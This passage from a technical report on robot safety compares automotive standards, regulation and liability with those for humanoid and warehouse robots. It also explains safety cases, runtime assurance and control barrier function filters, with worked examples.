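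The draft third edition of ISO 26262 also has a procedure for connecting a vehicle to equipment outside the standard's scope, such as a crane on a lorry. A company could use that procedure as a model for connecting an automotive computer to a robot's body. Doing so wouldn't bring the robot under the standard, which still applies only to road vehicles.

### Approval, liability and updates

In the EU, a public authority has to approve an automated car before the manufacturer sells it. US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and states such as California also require permits for driverless operation. In both places, companies often pay an outside assessor such as TÜV SÜD to check their work against ISO 26262.

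Most robot makers in the EU can declare for themselves that a machine complies with the law. However, the Machinery Regulation requires an independent body to assess safety functions that rely on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A network whose weights stay fixed after release doesn't obviously evolve, so companies and regulators may disagree about whether the requirement covers it. A humanoid that relied on such a network to detect people would be an important test case. The US has no general requirement for federal approval before a company sells a robot.

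The two industries also divide responsibility for integration differently. A carmaker sells a complete vehicle and must make sure its parts work together. Under ISO 10218, an industrial robot is partly completed machinery, and an integrator completes it by adding tools, sensors and barriers and assessing the risks at the site. A family that buys a humanoid robot has no integrator to check, for example, whether it can stop before it reaches the top of the stairs. The manufacturer therefore has to anticipate every home or give the robot a way to check for itself.

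The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make this question more pressing. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People harmed by a defective robot will be able to claim compensation from its manufacturer, and also from the maker of any component that caused the defect. The component maker can defend itself by showing that the finished product's design was at fault. A chip supplier could argue, for example, that the robot company ignored an assumption in the chip's safety manual.

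Updates are harder to handle in both industries. For cars, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing software updates and to check whether each one affects the vehicle's approval. If it does, they have to go back to the approval authority. ISO 26262 also requires engineers to analyse the effects of a change before they make it. That works well for ordinary code, where they can often trace which functions a change affects, but with a fine-tuned network the safest assumption is that an update affects everything the network does.

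Under the Machinery Regulation, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. Digital changes count, but only if the original manufacturer didn't foresee or plan them and they create or increase a risk. An integrator that fine-tuned a humanoid for a new job might therefore become its legal manufacturer. The robot's original maker could stay outside the definition by planning monthly updates from the start, but it would still have to make sure each version complied with the law.

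ISO 10218:2025 requires checks such as checksums on a robot's safety settings. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. Engineers could use one to confirm that a robot is running the network they tested, but not to determine whether a later version of the network is safe.

### Extending existing standards or writing new ones

Some engineers think the industry already has most of what it needs. Andrew Johnston of Imagination Technologies, a chip design company, told Semiconductor Engineering that developers risk "standards paralysis" because so many standards set similar requirements in slightly different ways. Most draw on IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, so a new set for humanoids could add to the confusion. Scott Best of Rambus, another chip company, argued in the same article that the car industry's progress in protecting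 chips from tampering applies directly to robots. He is probably right about chips, since an attacker who takes over the computer is dangerous in either machine.

Others say that the framework assumes the wrong kind of robot. A study group at the engineering association IEEE (2025) argues that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable without power. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also found that safety standards were adapting more slowly than the technology. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) call for mandatory testing and certification. They also warn that the EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation already overlap in confusing ways, which is a reason to fix existing laws before adding to them.

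ISO's structure allows for both approaches. Its general standards set out methods for any machine, such as how to assess risk or calculate a performance level. Standards for particular machines add specific requirements and take precedence where the two conflict. ISO 25785-1 can therefore keep the methods of ISO 13849-1 and add requirements for balance. ISO is also working on ISO 25874, a set of safety requirements common to service and industrial robots, which was at the working draft stage in April (ISO, 2026).

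This division seems right for falls and collisions, where engineers know what to measure. It helps much less when a robot hands over the wrong pills. Neither a performance level nor a balance test addresses whether an action makes sense in context, and so far researchers have only benchmarks for that.

China is writing new standards fastest. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including ones for safety, ethics and a unique identifier for each robot (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026). The six standards that take effect in April focus on capability. Under them, a robot should walk steadily at 1 m/s or more and succeed in at least 90% of one-armed grasps of rigid objects, or 85% for soft or fragile ones.

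One of the six also sets a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s for robots near people. Beijing Daily calls this both a recommended maximum and a safety red line, so it isn't clear how strictly it will apply. An empty-handed humanoid can stop from roughly that speed without taking another step, but one carrying a heavy box cannot.

Companies won't wait for the international standard. Xpeng plans to launch IRON about a year before ISO 25785-1 is due.

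## Rebuilding the safety case for a robot

A company that sells a humanoid before a standard exists for it has to make its own argument that the robot is safe. If the robot uses a driving model, the company already has a safety case for the car, and its engineers can check which parts of it still apply.

### Four steps

1. List every assumption in the driving safety case. For each claim, engineers write down what has to be true of the road, the car and the people nearby.
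2. Mark each assumption as still true for the robot, true only within limits, or false.
3. Attach new evidence or a new safeguard. If an assumption is still true, a test on the robot should confirm it. If it is true within limits, something has to keep the robot inside them. If it is false, the robot needs a different safeguard or a narrower job.
4. Name the sign in operation that would show the new answer has failed, and decide what the robot should do when that sign appears.

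The first step is difficult because people rarely write down what seems obvious. In episode 514 of the podcast *Embedded*, Koopman gives the hypothetical example of a rental scooter that brakes when the payment system flags the ride as unpaid. The code may meet every written requirement and still throw the rider off, because no requirement limits how hard the scooter may brake at speed. A car's safety case may likewise omit the assumption that the machine stays upright when it stops. Engineers can find some of these gaps by asking what was the same in every test. For instance, the camera was always at the same height, and nobody ever handed the car an object.

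The third step is to choose a remedy that fits the cause. Huang and colleagues group a model's problems on a new machine by what can fix them. More training data can help with unfamiliar scenes, but not with information that the sensors never capture or plans that arrive too late. The factory camera on their van failed the sensor check, which they fixed by adding another camera. A humanoid whose head camera can't see its feet also needs another sensor, and collecting more kitchen footage won't solve the problem.

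Safety engineers call the sign in the fourth step a safety performance indicator. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) describes attaching such indicators to the claims in a safety case to check whether their assumptions hold. A survey of robot safety, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), lists what engineers should specify for each one. For a warehouse robot's brakes, the entry might be:

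- **Assumption:** the robot stops within 0.7 metres from 1 m/s.
- **Signal:** the wheel sensors measure the distance at every stop.
- **Threshold:** any stop longer than 0.7 metres.
- **Response and deadline:** the robot halves its top speed before its next trip.
- **Person responsible:** the site's safety manager inspects the brakes and the floor.

### One model in two machines

Suppose a company takes a perception and planning model from its cars and fine-tunes a separate copy for each of two robots. One is a wheeled robot that carries boxes along marked warehouse aisles, where trained workers load and unload it. The other is a humanoid that does chores in a family home.

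| Assumption | Warehouse robot | Warning sign | Home humanoid | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and a fixed body | True within limits. Test the model with the robot's own cameras in every mapped area | A separate laser scanner detects people the model missed | False. Collect labelled data from the robot, and add force sensors | The robot touches things when the model predicted no contact |
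| Shared traffic rules | True within limits. Give workers priority and keep visitors out | People step into the robot's lane more often than expected | False. Plan for any movement a person can make, and limit contact forces | Someone moves faster than the assumed maximum, or a contact exceeds its limit |
| Stopping is safe | Still true. Measure stops with full loads, and keep fire exits clear | A stop takes longer than the measured worst case | False. Design and test a safe end state for each task | A stop ends in a fall, a spill or a dropped object |
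| Bounded conditions and tasks | Still true. Accept only listed loads and routes | A load or an aisle doesn't match the list | False for open requests. Allow only approved tasks, and check who is in the room | Reviewers find tasks the robot should have refused |
| A large record of exposure | False. Count hours near workers, starting with supervised trials | Near misses rise after an update | False. Count hours and contacts for each task, starting with a few supervised homes | One type of near miss rises after an update, or users report wrong deliveries |
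| Standards written for this machine | False for the car's standards. Use the one for driverless industrial trucks | The customer adds an arm or admits the public | False. Start from ISO 13482 and add requirements for balance | The owner uses the robot to lift a patient |

For the warehouse robot, two assumptions are still true, two are true within limits and two are false. All six are false for the humanoid, though restricting it to approved tasks would make the fourth true within limits.

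The warehouse robot does better largely because its operator can make an assumption true by painting lanes, training workers or refusing a load. The humanoid's problems also affect one another. How far it must stay from people depends on how quickly it can stop, which depends on what it is carrying, which depends on what its owner has asked for. In the warehouse, limiting the load also limits how long the robot takes to stop and how far it must stay from people.

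The warehouse robot's safety case covers only the conditions in which engineers tested it. Exponent (2026) gives the example of a robot validated for a mapped aisle but not for a loading dock, where obstacles behave less predictably. An order sending the robot to the dock would take it outside its safety case, so software should check each order before the robot starts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends such a check for every task, after which the software can allow the task, restrict it, refuse it or ask a person.

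The marks are also judgements. A company in a hurry to launch has a reason to write "true within limits" where "false" would be more accurate, so an outside assessor should review the marks.

### Runtime assurance

Some of these safeguards have to work even when the learned model is wrong. Engineers can build them using runtime assurance, which checks a controller's actions while the machine is operating.

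*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A separate system detected from the jet's path that it was about to hit the ground, then levelled the wings and pulled the jet up, without needing any information about what was wrong with the pilot.

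In a robot, the learned policy takes the pilot's place:

1. The untrusted policy proposes an action, such as rolling forward at 1 m/s.
2. A monitor predicts the state the robot would be in a moment later if it took that action.
3. A simpler fallback controller, which engineers have verified, is ready with an action of its own, such as braking in a straight line.
4. A switching rule decides which of the two actions reaches the motors.

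*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as an equation. In simplified form:

action sent = the policy's action, if the predicted next state is in S

action sent = the fallback's action, otherwise

S is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the robot safe. If the predicted next state is in S, the fallback will still work one step later. If it isn't, the fallback takes over now, while the robot is still in S. As long as the robot starts in S and the predictions are right, it stays in S.

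S excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph. It hasn't hit the wall, but braking can no longer save it. The monitor therefore has to act much earlier than a collision alarm might.

This design could help with updates. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and fallback again when the policy changes. A company that retrains its network every month would still have to test the new version, but the protection against collisions would not depend on those tests. This holds only if the robot's body and the fallback stay the same.

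The warehouse robot suits this approach because braking is a simple fallback. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to path-following by mobile robots, with a main controller trained by imitation. The system stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults. It also switches between several fallback controllers, because a single one with a small safe region would interrupt the main controller too often.

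The humanoid has no verified fallback because its balancing policy is a learned network. A safe-stoppability monitor can estimate which states belong in S, but it makes mistakes. Runtime assurance also leaves the choice of task unchecked. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has mainly covered collisions, road boundaries and whether a manoeuvre is feasible in driving.

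### Control barrier functions

Switching from the policy to full braking can make a robot jerk. A control barrier function can correct the policy more gently, changing its action only as much as safety requires.

Let x be the robot's state and u its action, and suppose the state changes according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. As Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, define it, h is a control barrier function if in every state the robot has some available action for which

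dh/dt = ∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ∇h is the gradient of h, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases with h. The condition lets h fall quickly far from the edge of the safe set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all at the edge. Ames and colleagues show that, under mild mathematical conditions, a controller that always meets this condition keeps the robot in the safe set. At each moment, a filter picks the allowed action closest to the one the policy proposed.

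Suppose the warehouse robot is rolling straight towards a worker who is standing still. The distance between them is d, the robot's speed is v, and the robot must stay at least 0.5 metres away. Then h = d − 0.5, and h falls at the rate v. If α(h) is simply h multiplied by 1 per second, the condition becomes:

v ≤ d − 0.5

If the policy keeps requesting 0.8 m/s, the filter changes the speed only when the robot gets close:

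| Distance to the worker | Highest speed allowed | Speed sent to the motors |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot must also be able to slow down as fast as the speed limit falls. At 1 m/s, that requires braking at 1 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 1.5 m/s² could not slow down fast enough at speeds above 1.5 m/s, so engineers would have to cap its speed at 1.5 m/s.

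If the worker walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 2.1. At two metres the robot already has to back away. If there is a rack behind it, no available action meets the condition and the guarantee no longer applies.

Researchers now put such filters around VLAs. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) reports a test on a real arm in which the unfiltered robot knocked over a bottle, while the filtered one went around it and finished the task. In a home, such a filter would also block handovers. *ProbeAct* (2026) handles a similar conflict by switching its filter off while the robot grasps and carries an object. Its barriers surround places where the robot has repeatedly failed, not people. A home robot would need a similar exception during handovers, when limits on contact force would have to protect the person instead.

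The filter's corrections can also disrupt the policy. According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), they may push a VLA into situations that its training demonstrations didn't cover. The paper proposes using more varied demonstrations to address this. Engineers should therefore test the policy with the filter running.

### When the policy and the monitor miss the same person

The proof is about the true distance to the worker, but the robot has only an estimate. If the estimate is 0.4 metres too long, the filter stops the robot when the worker seems to be 0.5 metres away but is really 0.1 metres away.

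If engineers know that the error in the estimated distance never exceeds ε, they can subtract ε from the estimate and lower the speed limit to match. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) develops a general version of this method for learned perception. But *ATOM-CBF* (2025) notes that the method covers only fixed, bounded errors. If the network misses the worker altogether, the estimated distance may be the ten metres to the far wall. The filter would then allow speeds up to 9.5 m/s and pass every action the policy proposed.

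*LeanSafeHRC* (2026) presents a monitor for robots that work beside people, with computer-checked proofs that it responds correctly to a given distance, speed or force. Proofs about the monitor's software can't show that the distance it receives is right.

Using one perception network for both the policy and the monitor therefore removes most of the protection. Suppose the network misses one crouching worker in 1,000. If a monitor with its own sensor also missed one in 1,000, and the two failed independently, both would miss only one worker in a million. If the monitor uses the same network, the rate stays at one in 1,000. With a separate sensor, the actual rate may fall between these two. For example, if dark clothing causes the monitor to miss 5% of the workers that the network misses, both miss one worker in 20,000. Engineers can measure that 5% by testing the monitor on cases where the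 network failed.

Koopman calls this a common cause failure. His example in the Embedded interview is the DC-10 airliner, which had three hydraulic lines so that it could survive the loss of one. All three ran together, and when a cargo door opened in flight, the cabin floor collapsed and cut them all. He also describes riding in a robotaxi whose emergency stop button was wired into the same computer that drove the car. A fault in that computer could have disabled the button.

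*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that separate sensors can still share a clock, a power supply or a calibration procedure. Some recent designs deliberately share more. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) proposes a filter guided by attention, the values that show which parts of the input a VLA is using. This may save computing time, but if the policy overlooks a child, the filter could lack information about the child too.

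Engineers can connect a separate laser scanner directly to the warehouse robot's brakes. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, because the robot can stop for anything in its lane. A humanoid reaching for a cup has objects all around its hand and must touch some of them. Its safety monitor has to distinguish the cup from a child's fingers, which probably requires another learned network with its own blind spots.

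### Vehicles as a template

Engineers and policy researchers disagree about how far cars should serve as a model for robots. Koopman explains in the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman* that he uses robotaxis to teach lessons he thinks apply to anything with AI in it. He wants developers to understand safety engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and how people interact with computers. He doesn't mean that robot makers should copy the tests used for cars. James (2026) quotes him in *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety* as saying there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety".

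Koopman also thinks that safety engineering has to change. In the talk summary *Embodied AI Safety*, he proposes moving from minimising overall risk to meeting many separate constraints. A humanoid robot might injure fewer people than ordinary housework does, but if most of the people it injured were toddlers, it could still violate a constraint on who bears the risk.

The SAE World Congress panel summarised by Li and colleagues similarly wants to keep hazard analysis, requirements tracing and layered safeguards, and to extend them to cover training data and performance that drifts over time. Several panellists come from the car industry, so they know these methods well and may be inclined to favour them.

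In *AI robots can go rogue* (Oxford Martin School, 2026), Barez argues that policymakers rely too heavily on the example of vehicles when they consider how to regulate robots. Self-driving cars work in a structured, mapped world with fixed traffic laws and predictable road layouts, and kitchens, schools and hospital rooms have nothing equivalent.

The worked table supports Barez's argument about the home humanoid, where all of the car's assumptions fail. The argument is weaker for warehouses, which can be more orderly than a street. The panel described roads as open systems with changing weather and unpredictable people, and the pedestrian in Tempe crossed where Uber's software did not account for people crossing.

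Barez mainly objects to the assumptions behind the car's rules, while Koopman and the panel mainly defend a method. The method can carry over to a robot even when every assumption fails, because applying it reveals the failures. Open-ended requests make it harder to apply, since hazard analysis depends on listing what could go wrong. The panel accepts that nobody can list every scenario even for a car, and recommends layered evidence, monitoring and clear operating limits instead. A robot sold to do whatever its owner asks doesn't have those limits, so a developer who applied the method honestly might conclude that the robot isn't ready for sale. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls self-driving "an engineering reference, rather than a direct template", which seems fair.

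Both sides want safeguards that work when the AI is wrong. Barez calls for a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms can't enter. Koopman's complaint about the robotaxi's stop button reflects the same concern, and the panel recommends fallback strategies. A warehouse robot can have both of Barez's safeguards today, but a humanoid would need a brake that keeps it balanced and zones that allow handovers.
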